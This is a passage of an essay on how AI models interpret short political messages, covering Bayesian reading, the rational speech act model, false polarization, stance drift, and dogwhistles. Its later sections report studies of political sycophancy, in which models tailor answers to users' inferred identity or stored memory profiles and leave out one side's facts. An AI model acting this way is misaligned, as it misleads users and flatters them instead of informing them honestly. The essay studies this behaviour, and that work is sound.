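Madsen and colleagues give the example of somebody who says "Napoleon betrayed his fellow animals." Most people who mention Napoleon mean the French emperor, so that reading has the higher prior. But hardly anybody would speak of the emperor's "fellow animals", so the speaker almost certainly means the pig in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*.

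The table applies the rule to "Billionaires shouldn't exist." Its figures are all invented and describe 1,000 people who might be writing to the assistant. Of these, 80 hold none of the three views and never type the sentence.

| View | People who hold it | Share who would type the sentence | People who type it | Probability of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should tax large fortunes far more. | 600 | 2% | 12 | 52% |
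| An economy that produces such fortunes is unjust. | 300 | 3% | 9 | 39% |
| The state should seize the fortunes. | 20 | 10% | 2 | 9% |

The sentence is evidence for the seizure reading, because people who want seizure are five times as likely to type it as people who want higher taxes. It raises the probability of the seizure reading from 2% to 9%. But 30 times as many people want higher taxes as want seizure, so the tax reading is still six times as likely.

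The same invented figures can be applied to "Immigration is out of control." Suppose 600 people think border procedures are failing, 300 think the numbers are too high and 20 consider immigrants unwelcome. If each group types the sentence at the same rate as the corresponding group in the previous example, the hostile reading again has a probability of 9%. The real figures surely differ between the two messages and between countries. But an assistant needs evidence, such as a good survey, before it assigns a higher starting probability to the extreme reading of one message than to that of the other.

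### When the extreme reading becomes likely

Even if all 20 people who want seizure typed the sentence, they would be 20 of the 41 people typing it, or 49%. Their share would also be 49% if they typed it at the original rate and everyone else became ten times less likely to, perhaps because moderates had come to prefer "Tax the rich." A phrase can therefore become a sign of an extreme view even if extremists don't change how they talk.

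The prior matters just as much. If the assistant believed that 100 people wanted seizure when 20 did, it would give that reading a probability of 32%. People and models can both misjudge how common extreme views are, and Bayes' rule doesn't correct that mistake.

Context can change either estimate. On a forum for revolutionaries, perhaps 200 people in 1,000 want higher taxes, 300 object to the economic system and 400 want seizure. If the typing rates stayed the same, the probability that the user wants seizure would be 75%. The hostile reading of the immigration message would likewise be more probable on a site for people who want immigrants expelled.

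Earlier messages also affect the probabilities. Suppose the user has already asked how governments have seized private property, and people who want seizure are ten times as likely as others to ask this. The probability of the seizure reading then rises from 9% to 49%. It doesn't rise further because history students also ask about seizures.

A follow-up question can lower the probability of an extreme reading. Suppose the user adds "What tax rate would that take?" Suppose also that, among people who type the original sentence, 30% of those who want higher taxes would add this question, compared with 10% of those who object to the system and 5% of those who want seizure. The probabilities of the three readings become 78%, 20% and 2%. "How long does an asylum claim take now?" would similarly raise the probability of the reading about border procedures.

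Multiplying in each new clue like this assumes that the clues are independent once the reading is fixed, but often they aren't. A user on a revolutionary forum will probably use the forum's vocabulary, whatever they mean by it, so the vocabulary is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What the user could have typed instead

The typing rates above were made up. The rational speech act model tries to derive such rates from the other things a speaker could have said. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, explain it with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker says "My friend has glasses," when the only other sentence available is "My friend has a hat." People tend to think the friend is the one with only glasses. The model reaches the same answer in three steps, where w is a possible state of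 the world (here, which face is the friend) and u is the sentence:

1. An imaginary literal listener drops every face for which the sentence is false: P_Lit(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w). The term ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the sentence is true of that face and 0 if it is false. "Hat" leaves one face, and "glasses" leaves two, at 50% each.
2. The speaker tends to choose the sentence that would make this listener most confident of the right face: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × log P_Lit(w | u)). The number α sets how reliably she picks the best sentence. If α is 1 and her friend has both items, she says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third. If her friend has only glasses, she always says "glasses".
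3. The actual listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w). If the faces were equally likely at the start, "glasses" now points to the face with only glasses with a probability of 75%.

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) first tested the model, using sets of simple shapes and 745 participants in the United States. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given shape. A second group learned only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word, and bet on which shape it referred to. These bets measured the prior. A third group saw the actual word, such as "blue", and made the same bet. The prior alone correlated only weakly with the third group's bets (0.19), but combining it with the model's likelihoods raised the correlation to 0.99, or 0.87 without the predictions of 0 and 100.

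This is impressive, but the speakers had very few words to choose from. Someone with a political opinion can express it in many more ways, and the result depends heavily on which ones the listener considers. Suppose the three readings of "Billionaires shouldn't exist" start out equally likely, α is 1, and the assistant considers only one alternative, "Tax billionaires far more." A user who wanted higher taxes would probably have typed that, so the tax reading falls to 11% and the other two rise to 44% each. If the assistant also considers "Seize their fortunes," which a user who wanted seizure could have typed, the seizure reading drops to 17%. If it then adds a plain sentence for the view that the economy is unjust, all three readings return to a third.

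"If they only meant higher taxes, they would have said so" is therefore a poor argument unless the interpreter applies it to every reading, and so is "If they only meant the asylum backlog, they would have said so." How people work out the alternatives is an open question, according to Goodman and Frank.

The model can also account for what discourages a speaker from using a sentence, such as the effort of producing it. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, listeners took into account how quickly the speaker could type on an on-screen keyboard. A familiar slogan is quick to type, so the assistant can infer little from a user choosing it over a precise sentence. Embarrassment might also discourage someone with a disreputable view from stating it plainly, so the lack of a plain statement is weaker evidence against that reading.

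*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener's role in explaining how people infer unstated meanings is unclear. It also calls the model's speaker naive because she plans for a hearer who understands only literal meanings. That complaint seems fair for slogans, since people who type them presumably expect a less literal reading. The model is still a useful reminder to compare the sentence with what each kind of user would otherwise have typed.

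### Guessing who is speaking

In a later version of the model, the listener is also unsure what kind of speaker they are dealing with, and infers this together with the meaning:

P_L(w, s | u) ∝ P_S(u | w, s) × P(s) × P(w)

Here s can stand for the speaker's topic, knowledge or use of words. In Goodman and Frank's example, someone says that an electric kettle cost $1,000. Since hardly any kettle costs that much, the listener concludes that the speaker is probably complaining about the price rather than reporting it. Political exaggeration may work the same way. Hardly anyone who types "out of control" means it literally, so the phrase probably expresses frustration. Likewise, few people who type "Billionaires shouldn't exist" mean that particular people shouldn't be alive.

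In Burnett's *Sociolinguistic Interaction and Identity Construction*, the listener infers the speaker's persona, a bundle of traits such as competent, casual and masculine. People do infer such traits from small differences in speech. In one experiment, listeners rated speakers as more educated when they said "working" than when they said "workin'".

In Burnett's model, these conclusions depend on the listener's stereotypes. For example, the model treats raised pitch in British men's speech as a sign only of incompetence. A listener who doesn't associate competence with masculinity gives a man speaking this way a 50% chance of having a masculine persona, while a listener who thinks incompetent people are seldom masculine gives him about 25%. This matches an experiment in which only listeners with traditional views about men heard raised pitch as less masculine. However, Burnett chose the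 listeners' starting beliefs to represent that result, so the match shows that the model can describe the result, but not that it could have predicted it.

A strong enough prior makes the speaker's choices almost irrelevant. In Burnett's *Signalling Games, Sociolinguistic Variation, and the Construction of Style* (2019), imaginary listeners start out 97% sure that George W. Bush is inarticulate and aloof, and they remain more than 90% sure however he pronounces his t's. A weaker prior that Nancy Pelosi is inarticulate also outweighs her careful pronunciation. An assistant as sure as Bush's listeners about what kind of person complains about billionaires or immigration would learn very little from anything else the user wrote.

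The assistant could also count the same evidence twice. Suppose it infers from "Immigration is out of control" that the user is probably hostile to immigrants, then treats that guess as a new reason to read the sentence as hostile. With the invented figures, applying the typing rates twice raises the probability of the hostile reading from 9% to 28%, although the assistant has learned nothing new. The probability of the seizure reading of the other message would rise by the same amount.

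Language models can also overreact to the evidence they have. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) compared three models' judgments of a speaker's competence, helpfulness and other traits with those of 371 people. In one scenario, the speaker told either an insurance agent or, in a more casual version, a friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". The models always got the direction of the significant human effects right, but often exaggerated their size. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means that a model's effects were off, on average, by the full size of the human ones, GPT-4o mini scored 0.39, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.54 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.48.

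Asking the models to consider several things the speaker might know or want improved Claude's score to 0.31 and Gemini's to 0.85, but made almost no difference to GPT's. Asking them to reason about alternative wordings worsened Claude's and Gemini's scores. Only the two instructions together improved all three scores. These models are now old, and the price of a bicycle isn't a political issue. But a model with the same tendency could correctly recognize that "Billionaires shouldn't exist" is a little more typical of radicals, then treat it as much stronger evidence that the user is a radical than it is.

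### Bayesian charity

According to an argument known as Bayesian charity, an interpreter should use prior probabilities to decide what a speaker means. Since few people hold an unpopular position, the interpreter should want a clearer statement before attributing it to anyone, and should otherwise assume the most popular position that fits the words. For example, an interpreter need not check what a speaker meant by a remark suggesting that the moon landing was real, but should check if the remark suggests that the United States has an underground base on Mars. By this standard, neither short message is clear enough to justify attributing an extreme view to the user.

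The number of people who hold a view is at least some evidence that the user holds it. Some critics say that looking for the most sensible or strongest version of a claim is a better way to find the truth than looking for the most popular one. That may be so if the aim is to find out whether billionaires should exist, but the user may not have had the strongest version in mind.

A better objection is that popularity is only the prior, and the interpreter always has other evidence. Defenders of Bayesian charity accept this, but someone who habitually chooses the most popular reading ignores that evidence. If 5% of the people who think the economy is unjust typed the sentence, instead of 3%, 15 of them would have typed it, compared with 12 people who wanted higher taxes. The sentence would then more likely mean that the economy is unjust, although only half as many people hold that view. Popularity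 also depends on the group. At a flat-Earth convention, for example, the belief that the Earth is flat would be the popular one.

The rule is also unfair to people who do hold unpopular views. The two users in 23 who want the state to seize fortunes would always get a reply about tax rates, as if nobody held their view.

### Where probability and charity part

Rob Bensinger argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* that what a person believes is a factual question, and that "charity" confuses being friendly to people with having accurate beliefs about them. Bensinger prefers the term "non-uncharitableness", which means correcting for one's tendency to think too badly of political opponents. An assistant that has corrected for that bias has no reason to adjust the probabilities further in the user's favour.

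The comments on Bensinger's post include a good defence of charitable reading. Suppose someone keeps talking about "cake" but mentions putting it in their purse. A listener should consider what else "cake" could mean to this person, because people usually try to make sense. On this view, a reading is more likely to be right if it makes sense, and the listener can use Bayes' rule to account for that.

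Charity also helps interpreters find readings before they weigh them. An interpreter who has thought only of seizure will give that reading a probability of 100%, so they should search hard for reasonable readings, then weigh these alongside the unflattering ones.

Sometimes the most probable reading is an unflattering one. If a user types "Billionaires shouldn't exist. Take everything they own," by far the likeliest reading is that they want billionaires' wealth seized. If another types "Immigration is out of control. I don't want these people here," by far the likeliest reading is that they are hostile to immigrants. An assistant that charitably looked for a milder meaning would probably misunderstand both users. It can be polite to them without pretending that they said something else.

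Writing one reply for both the likely user and the sympathetic one doesn't seem to work well either. One commenter on Bensinger's post describes writing replies that would sound like a polite request for clarification to a sympathetic reader and like a refutation to a foolish one, but they mostly confused the other person.

Even when the probabilities are well calculated, the most likely reading can easily be wrong for a particular user. In the original example, the tax reading is the best guess, but 11 of the 23 people who type the sentence mean something else. The figures also cover only the content of the message, not its purpose. Suppose that, of the 12 who want higher taxes, five want to hear objections, four want to know how much money a tax would raise, and three are venting. If the other 11 are similarly divided, the most likely combination of content and purpose fits only five of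 the 23 people. Whether the assistant should answer based on such a guess or ask what the user means depends partly on how bad a mistake would be for the user.

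## When models attribute views the user did not state

In the invented figures for "Billionaires shouldn't exist," only 20 people in 1,000 wanted the state to seize large fortunes. In practice, an interpreter has to estimate such numbers, and people tend to be bad at estimating what their political opponents think. Language models learn from what people write, and experiments suggest that the models make similar mistakes, sometimes larger ones.

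### What people get wrong about their opponents

False polarization is the belief that political camps are further apart than they are. The best-known evidence for it comes from *The Perception Gap*, a study by More in Common, which researches political division. With the polling company YouGov, the organization asked 2,100 Americans what they believed and what they thought the other side believed. Democrats and Republicans both thought that almost twice as many of their opponents held "extreme" views as really did.

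According to the American broadcaster VOA, Democrats think only about half of Republicans see any good in immigration that is properly controlled, but the real figure is 85%. Republicans make a similar mistake when they think almost half of Democrats believe most police are bad people, since only 15% do.

The people most involved in politics had the most distorted view of the other side. Politically disengaged Americans were three times as accurate as the most committed progressives and conservatives. People who posted about politics on social media misjudged the other side by an average of 29 points, compared with 18 for those who didn't, although only about a quarter of Americans said they posted. More in Common's findings don't establish causation. But if models learn about partisans largely from online text, they are probably learning much of it from people who misjudge the other side.

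In this research, More in Common calls a view extreme if the other party would see it that way, without judging how extreme it is objectively. So the doubling mostly means that people overestimate how many opponents disagree with them on key issues.

Another reason for caution is that people misjudge percentages in general. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) attributes the overestimation of minority groups to ordinary features of cognition. People usually overestimate small shares of a population and underestimate large ones, whatever the group. That could account for much of the gap when people estimate 15% as almost half or 85% as about half. It fits less well with a result in More in Common's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other*, where 93% of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility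 to learn from their past and Democrats guessed 35%. A pull towards the middle wouldn't carry an estimate that far past it.

*American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, by Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, poses the most serious challenge. In earlier studies, people usually estimated where the "average" Democrat or Republican stood. Dias and colleagues instead gave people 20 tokens for each party and asked them to place each token on an 11-point scale, as if it were one party member answering a question about abortion, border control or gun control. Across five studies with 9,405 participants, people overestimated and underestimated the extremity of the average partisan about equally often. But they underestimated the spread of views within each party by more than a factor of two, and made almost the same mistake about their own party.

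Part of the explanation may be whom people picture. Druckman, Klar and colleagues, in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, found that people asked about "Democrats" or "the Republican Party" picture politically engaged ideologues rather than typical voters. Placing 20 separate tokens might make it easier to remember the typical voters. But the matter isn't settled, because *Partisans Overestimate Their Side’s Intolerance*, a series of four studies with 7,082 participants, found that partisans exaggerate how extreme even their own side is.

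Underestimating how much people in a political group disagree may mislead a reader of a short message more than misjudging the group's average view. A reader who knows the average Republican's position on the border can still wrongly assume that nearly all Republicans share it. They would then be too sure about what "Immigration is out of control" means, and might never consider that the user wants faster procedures and more visas. Similarly, a reader who thinks the left is uniform would overlook the possibility that a user who types "Billionaires shouldn't exist" opposes a wealth tax.

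### Why a rare view can seem typical

*Stereotypes*, by Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, explains such errors with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described. When people judge a group, they give too much weight to traits that are more common in it than in some comparison group. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, by Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), gives the example of red hair, which many people associate with the Irish. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide.

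A ratio measures how representative a view is of a group:

P(view | group) / P(view | comparison group)

Suppose 20% of people on the left and 5% of people on the right want the state to seize billionaires' fortunes. The view is representative of the left in the sense that people on the left are four times as likely to hold it, even though 80% of them don't. Likewise, the view that immigrants are unwelcome would be representative of the right if 20% of the right and 5% of the left held it.

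A simple formula turns this ratio into a mistaken belief:

perceived P(view | group) ∝ P(view | group) × [P(view | group) / P(view | comparison group)]^θ

The number θ is the weight a person puts on the contrast between the groups. If θ is 0, they perceive the group accurately. If θ is 1, they give the contrast full weight, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. For the people who hold the extreme view, multiply 0.20 by 0.20/0.05, which gives 0.80.
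2. For the people who don't, multiply 0.80 by 0.80/0.95, which gives about 0.67.
3. Divide 0.80 by the total of 1.47, which gives 54%.

A view that one person in five holds now seems to be the majority view. With half the weight (θ = 0.5), the perceived share would be 35%. The perceived share also depends on the comparison group. If 15% of the other side held the view instead of 5%, the perceived share at full weight would be only 26%.

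Bordalo and colleagues say that stereotypes formed this way contain a "kernel of truth", since the groups really do differ. That makes the mistake easy to defend. If someone objects that most people on the left don't want to seize anything, a defender can correctly reply that most people who do want to are on the left (80% of them, if the two groups are the same size). But the interpreter wants to know how likely someone on the left is to hold the view, and that probability is still 20%. Using 54% as the prior in Bayes' rule would inflate the result.

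### Models and party positions

Jeoung and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate in this way. They used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey that asks people to place themselves and each party on scales, such as one from 1 (a government health insurance plan) to 7 (private insurance). They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, to place the parties, then compared the answers with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves.

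The models got the direction right but made the parties look further apart than they were, and further apart than human respondents did. To measure this, Jeoung and colleagues used a number γ, defined by

predicted average = (1 + γ) × the party's real average − γ × the other party's real average

An accurate prediction has a γ of 0. The human respondents' γ averaged 0.44 across the questions, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. If Republicans actually averaged 4.5 on a question and Democrats 3.5, the predicted Republican average would be 4.9 for the human respondents, 5.4 for GPT-4, and 6.2 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. These γ averages are rough because the results varied widely between questions.

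The test question is about where "the Democratic Party" stands, but the answer counted as correct is based on the views of ordinary Democrats. A party's politicians and platform can be further from the centre than its voters, so some of the apparent exaggeration may be a reasonable answer to the question as worded. This doesn't explain why most of the models exaggerated more than people who answered the same question.

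Simple instructions reduced exaggeration in the models that exaggerated most. The researchers warned the models about the heuristic, asked them for reasons, or asked them to revise their first answer in light of the warning. GPT-4's score on a separate measure of exaggeration fell from 115 to 33 when it had to give reasons, and to 25 when it revised its answer. Qwen2.5's score started at 11 and hardly changed, and the warning alone raised the score of a small Llama 3 model.

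The study appeared in January 2025, and its models are long out of date. Its questions were also about parties, whereas an assistant has to interpret one person's words. More recent experiments come closer to that task.

### How a moderate view becomes a strong one

A newer experiment tested whether a model could recognize a moderate position in an argument it had written to express that position. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". For each one, they told a model to write an argument of up to 100 words from one of five stances, without naming the stance: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree, or disagree strongly. In a new session with no memory of the first, the same model read the argument and chose which of the five stances it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on each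 proposition.

The stance preservation rate is the share of trials in which the model recovered the original stance, averaged over all propositions and stances. Choosing at random would score 0.2. With the default instructions, GPT-4.1 did best of the nine models, at 0.686, and GPT-3.5 did worst, at 0.438. The newer GPT-5.4 scored only 0.593.

GPT-5.4 recovered nearly all strong stances but hardly any moderate ones. The table shows how often it recovered each stance by default and in the best configuration that Liu and colleagues found.

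| Original stance | Default | Reflection with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 91.8% |

By default, more than three-quarters of the "agree" arguments were classified as "agree strongly". Liu and colleagues call this polarization, and it made up about 80% of GPT-5.4's errors. All nine models strengthened moderate stances more often than they weakened strong ones. Difficulty judging strength of opinion doesn't explain this on its own, because it should produce both errors about equally often.

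The overall rate weights all five stances equally, which inflates the score of a model that does well at the extremes. If users were evenly divided among the three middle stances, GPT-5.4 would preserve only 33% of their views by default.

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o-mini, such as shuffling the order of the options, providing worked examples, and asking the model to check its answer, but none made much difference. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work raised its rate only from 0.593 to 0.613, and asking it to check as an impartial third party raised the rate to 0.637. When the researchers also increased its reasoning effort, the rate rose to 0.775. Most of this large improvement came from moderate stances, though the model became worse at recognizing neutral arguments.

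GPT-5.4 makes errors both when it writes arguments and when it reads them. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues gave nine people 100 of its arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned" and took their majority opinion as the correct reading. The readers thought all 20 arguments meant to agree with the proposition disagreed with it, so the error was in the writing. They recognized the arguments meant to express ordinary disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently read these as strong disagreement, so that error was in the reading. Individual readers matched the majority 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4.

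This comparison covers only one proposition, and an odd one to give an AI model. The human score is also slightly inflated because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority. A hundred words arguing for one side can easily sound like strong agreement, so some of the drift on the other propositions may come from the task. A person who mildly supports a fuel tax would probably mention a doubt or two.

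An assistant can exaggerate a user's view both when it reads the message and when it writes on the user's behalf. Suppose a user who mildly favours higher taxes on the rich types "Billionaires shouldn't exist" and asks for help turning it into a letter to a newspaper. The assistant may read the message as a strong view and then write a letter that is stronger still. The same could happen to a user who thinks border procedures need some improvement and wants to write to a politician about immigration. If the politician's office uses a model to summarize its mail, the view is interpreted again before it reaches the politician.

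Liu and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes reversed a stance when the reasoning involved several negatives, and that propositions containing words like "ban" often coincided with reversals. This is only their impression from reading the arguments, and GPT-5.4 reversed a stance in fewer than 2% of trials. But "Billionaires shouldn't exist" contains a negative, so a model deciding whether a user "disagrees" with it could get the user's position backwards.

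A model may even infer a user's stance from what someone else wrote. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. The researchers hid a user's latest message and asked a model to guess whether the user was positive, neutral or negative about the AI model under discussion. In 78% of cases, the guess matched the stance a model found when given the full conversation. The researchers then rewrote the last message by someone else in the thread. Paraphrasing it barely affected the guess. Adding supportive arguments moved the guess towards positive by an average of 45% of the distance from neutral to positive, and replacing the message with a meme moved it by 49%.

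The user hadn't said anything new, though some of this shift is reasonable because people sometimes change their minds when they read a good argument. An assistant should be careful when someone pastes in a heated thread about asylum hotels or a billionaire's yacht and adds one line, since the strongest opinions in the message may not be the user's.

### Inferring views from who the user is

An assistant may also have information about the user from a profile or an earlier conversation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards the belief it attributes to the user. The user may have stated that belief, or the model may have inferred it from the kind of person the user seems to be.

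Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated these two causes in an experiment with 13 models. They wrote 450 short news items on economic policy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with evidence for both left and right. One reported that stricter air-quality standards had brought more investment in renewable energy but higher costs for manufacturers. The models commented on each item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political type, with an opinion from the user, or with both. The descriptions covered nine groups that the Pew Research Center had identified among Americans, from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

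All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with the description, although the user had expressed no opinion about the news item. The gap between a model's shifts for right-wing and left-wing users ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. Most models also moved towards the user's opinion when it was stated. In that case, Llama 3.3 had the largest gap, at 10.3 points, while Qwen3-32B hardly moved, at 1.1.

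Models that responded more to a user's identity tended to respond less to the user's stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. A test that uses only stated opinions could therefore make a model that heavily stereotypes users look resistant to sycophancy. Kimi K2.5 moved against stated opinions, leaning left when the user argued for the right and vice versa.

When the models had both a description of the user and the user's stated opinion, the effect was usually close to that of the stronger clue alone, not the sum of the two. But the models could follow the stereotype suggested by the description instead of the view the user had stated. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" gave a left-wing opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about seven points to the right.

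The set-up probably exaggerates the effect. The instructions told the model that it was writing for a user with this background and asked for an opinion, which comes close to inviting it to tailor its answer. The descriptions were also openly political, whereas a user's age or job would reveal much less about their views. The models scoring the comments disagreed more when both clues were present, so the seven-point shifts are approximate. The 13 models were mostly small or openly available, and immigration wasn't among the five subjects. Still, the experiment shows that a model can supply the opinion itself when told what type of person is asking.

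Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, looked at what ChatGPT infers when nobody names a political type. They gave it four opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, that were typical of either Republicans or Democrats. They either entered these as custom instructions, which a user writes once for all conversations, or discussed them with ChatGPT until it saved them to its memory. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations.

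None of the four opinions was about immigration. But when the researchers asked for three ways to improve America, the version with Republican-leaning custom instructions suggested finishing physical barriers on the border and admitting immigrants on merit. Asked how to improve the world, it again recommended securing borders, to protect national identity. The version with Democratic-leaning instructions suggested automatic voter registration and clean energy for America. The answers about how climate change affects the world were all much alike, and the choice of news stories showed no political pattern.

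Karadal and Keküllüoğlu collected only one answer to most questions in each condition, so chance could explain some of the differences. They used GPT-4o, which is now old. The border answers are still a striking example of a model assuming political views the user didn't state. Plenty of people who oppose gun control also want more immigration, and someone with those views might type "Immigration is out of control" because their employees can't get visas.

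### Memory and long conversations

These personas were artificial. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then added this history to new requests, either as the full conversation or as a short memory profile that a model had extracted from it.

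One test measured how readily five models took the user's side in ten personal conflicts where the Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Without any history, the share of replies that didn't even hint that the user was wrong ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Memory profiles raised that share by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

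The full conversations had a smaller effect on those three models, between 2 and 12 points, although they contained everything in the profiles and more. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that came with each profile mattered more than the facts in it. Conversations unrelated to the user also raised the rate for some models, by 15 points for Llama. So an assistant can become more agreeable without learning anything about the user.

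In the other test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, once with the student's history and once without. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how close each explanation was to their own views. History alone made no significant difference to the average rating. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could guess those views accurately. When the guess was very accurate, they moved about a quarter to half a point closer.

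The test couldn't really detect tailoring to a wrong guess. If a model mistakes a moderate for a radical and adjusts its explanation to match, the student will rate the result as further from their views, and the researchers won't count it as sycophancy. Students rated the two explanations differently about half the time. Some of that is probably chance, and mistaken tailoring may explain some of the rest. Wrong guesses weren't rare. Students found Claude's description of their politics at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%, though in some of the remaining cases the model declined to guess.

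A profile can still help an assistant interpret a message. If it records that the user lives in Canada, the assistant knows which country's immigration figures to look up. If the user said last week that their spouse's visa was late, "Immigration is out of control" is more likely to be about procedures. These details concern the user's situation or the subject of the message. The fact that a user owns a gun, goes to church, or studies sociology is much weaker evidence of what they mean, and an assistant that relies on it could wrongly assume that the user holds the typical view of a group.

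### Lecturing and agreeing

An assistant that attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it can harm them by arguing against the view or by going along with it.

Suppose a user types "Immigration is out of control", thinking of the asylum backlog. An assistant that assumes they dislike immigrants might reply that immigrants contribute a great deal and deserve respect. To get an answer about the backlog, the user, who may be an immigrant, now has to deny a prejudice they never expressed. A user who types "Billionaires shouldn't exist" and wants a higher top rate of tax might get a warning about what happened when revolutionary governments seized private property. Both replies could be accurate and still be insulting. More in Common found that people with a more exaggerated picture of their opponents were more likely to call them "hateful", "ignorant" and "bigoted", and a model that has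 learned the same picture may take on some of that hostile tone.

There is little direct evidence that models lecture people for views those people don't hold. The closest result is that Kimi K2.5 leaned away from whatever the user argued, but those users did hold the views. The evidence that models agree with views the user did not state is much stronger, since all 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested leaned towards an opinion the user had never given.

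Agreement is also harder for the user to notice. An assistant might tell the person worried about the backlog that the country has let in far too many people, or tell the person who wants a higher tax that no billionaire came by their money honestly. A user who feels the assistant is on their side has little reason to object, and may leave with a more extreme view than they had before. They may also miss facts they needed. Fu and colleagues found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user, compared with 20% when it had a description of the user and 28% when it had the user's opinion.

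Training a model to agree less would not by itself stop it from attributing views to users that they did not state. If it still misreads the user, it will argue with the imagined view instead of endorsing it. Kimi K2.5 would look independent to a user who gave it only an opinion, but would seem to flatter a user who gave it only a profile. In both cases, before deciding whether to agree, the assistant should check whether the user stated the view it is about to answer or whether it inferred that view from the kind of person who usually expresses it.

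## Coded language, provocation and bad faith

Some people choose a short political claim because they can deny what they meant by it. They want certain readers to see a hostile message and everyone else to see an ordinary opinion. An assistant that always reads such a claim as an ordinary opinion helps them by treating it as respectable, and may even polish it for publication.

Journalists helped to spread one such message during the 1988 presidential race between George H. W. Bush and Michael Dukakis. An advertisement told the story of Willie Horton, a prisoner who attacked a couple in their home while on temporary leave under a scheme in Dukakis's state. It showed a photograph of Horton, who was black, but never mentioned race. *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2016) describes how news programmes gave the advertisement enormous airtime in stories about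 crime or negative campaigning. The more people saw it, the more likely racially resentful voters were to favour Bush. That link began to weaken when the politician Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist and people started discussing race openly.

Experiments by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg support this explanation. Racial resentment was related to people's policy preferences after they watched an implicitly racial advertisement, but not after an explicitly racial one. So a reader who politely ignores a hidden message may make it more effective.

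### How coded language works

Coded language is also called a dogwhistle. *Signaling without Saying*, a book by the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready, uses game theory to model two kinds of dogwhistle, according to Blackwell's. McCready's *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (2020) gives examples of both.

An identifying dogwhistle signals the speaker's identity to some listeners. In 2003, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners heard a platitude, but evangelical Christians recognized one of their own phrases. An enriching dogwhistle also adds meaning to the claim itself. When the Republican politician Paul Ryan complained in 2014 about men not working "in our inner cities", many people took him to mean African American neighbourhoods. To hear that meaning, a listener first has to recognize what sort of speaker would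 use the phrase that way.

Henderson and McCready conclude that a coded phrase is itself associated with a type of speaker, and that only some listeners know about the association. The hidden message can't simply be a second dictionary meaning, because the speaker can deny it. Someone who mentions "welfare" can deny having anything against social programmes, whereas someone who calls a German a "kraut" can't sensibly claim to have said nothing against Germans. The hidden message also doesn't follow from the literal content alone, because "downtown neighborhoods" describes much the same places as "inner city" without sending the same signal.

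Their model extends Burnett's, in which a listener infers the speaker's persona from their words, by letting listeners disagree about how likely such a person is to use a given phrase. Suppose an audience has 50 insiders, who like a certain persona, and 50 outsiders, who dislike it just as much. Everyone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker has it. The insiders know that people with this persona are nine times as likely as others to use a certain phrase, so when they hear it, their estimate rises to 50%. The outsiders notice nothing, so their estimate stays at 10%.

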